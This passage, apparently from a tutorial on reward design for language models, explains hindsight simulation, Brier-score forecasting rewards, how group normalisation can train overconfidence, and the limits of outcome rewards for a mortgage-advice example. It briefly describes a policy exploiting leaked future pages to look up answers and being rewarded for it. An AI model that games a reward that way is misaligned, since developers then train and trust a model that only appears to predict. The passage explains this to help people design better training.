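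Hindsight worked well in the shop because the product table already contained the important facts, and the simulated purchase revealed them to the rater. In the mortgage example, a simulation could also reveal the early repayment charge. The simulated borrower would move abroad, receive a £6,000 bill and rate the advice poorly.

Future interest rates are unknown, so the simulator has to predict them. If it predicts that rates will rise, as the assistant did, it will keep generating borrowers who are glad they took the five-year deal. The rating then contains no more information about interest rates than the original advice, even though it looks like feedback from experience. The same problem arises if the simulator has no information about the charge, so hindsight simulation is limited by how accurate and complete the simulator's information about the world is.

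### Real outcomes as rewards

Real outcomes provide evidence independent of both the answer and the judge, and they don't have to be simulated. Forecasting is the clearest case. A policy gives a probability $p$ that an event will happen by a certain date. Once the outcome is known, the policy receives a penalty of $(p-o)^2$, called the *Brier score*, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened by that date and 0 if it did not.

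This penalty rewards honest uncertainty. The table shows three forecasts of an event whose true chance is 70%.

| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Under a squared-error penalty, an honest forecast does best on average. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the average penalty is $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which is lowest at $p=q$. Human raters, by contrast, often notice fewer errors in answers that sound certain.

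#### Luck

On any one question, though, the worse forecast can score higher by luck. The 100% forecast beats the 70% forecast whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten. It scores lower on average only because its penalty is so large the other three times.

A common step in the training algorithm can erase that penalty. The version in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With only two forecasts in a group, this turns the better reward into +1 and the worse into −1, however large the gap. The 100% forecast then gets +1 seven times out of ten and −1 the other three, an average of +0.4, so training pushes the policy toward overconfidence. Without the division, the forecast averages −0.045, and training pushes the policy away from overconfidence.

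Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) removed this division, among other changes, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions, most of them generated by a program. Averaging seven of its forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.193, about as accurate as o1, OpenAI's much larger reasoning model from 2024. Its stated probabilities also matched actual frequencies more closely than o1's.

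Luck is a bigger problem for advice, where each case differs and the results vary more. Suppose the borrower has an even chance of moving, and that in two years the interest rate is equally likely to be 3.5%, 4.5% or 5.5%. Compared with the two-year deal, the five-year deal has these results:

| What happens | Chance | Gain or loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| She stays and rates rise | 1 in 6 | +£8,000 |
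| She stays and rates are 4.5% | 1 in 6 | +£2,000 |
| She stays and rates fall | 1 in 6 | −£4,000 |
| She moves | 1 in 2 | −£4,000 |

The advice costs the borrower £1,000 on average, but it looks good a third of the time. Developers would need results from about 84 borrowers in the same position before the average loss was twice its margin of error. Few real cases are that similar, and borrowers who face the same interest rates don't provide independent evidence about those rates.

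#### Delay

The full result of the five-year deal won't be known until it ends, by which time the developers will have replaced the model several times. In forecasting, developers can partly avoid this delay by training on past questions whose answers they already know. The policy must then have no access to anything written after the forecast date, either from pretraining or from a search. Even one leaked page could let the policy look up the answer instead of predicting it, and training would reward it for doing so.

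Developers could use old records of borrowers' mortgage choices, but this is harder because people who chose different mortgages may also have differed in other ways. Borrowers who expected to move probably avoided the five-year deal, so the records would make it look safer than it is for someone with a job offer abroad.

#### Unseen alternatives

A forecast about interest rates doesn't normally change them, so developers can sample eight forecasts on one question and score all of them against the same outcome. If they sample eight pieces of advice for a borrower, the borrower can follow only one, so the training algorithm has no outcomes for the other seven.

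Past interest rates and charges are on record, so someone can work out much of what a different mortgage would have cost. This kind of comparison is rarely possible in medicine. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody can observe whether the same patient would have recovered without it. A randomised trial can estimate the average difference by giving similar groups different treatments, but it doesn't show what would have happened to any one person under the other treatment. Chatbots also answer many questions that no one has tested this way.

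Outcome rewards therefore suit the predictions within advice better than the advice as a whole. A policy could learn from past data to estimate how likely rates are to rise and use that estimate when advising the borrower, but she would still have to tell it her aims. She may gladly give up £1,000 on average for five years of fixed payments, and a reward based only on money saved would count that as a mistake.
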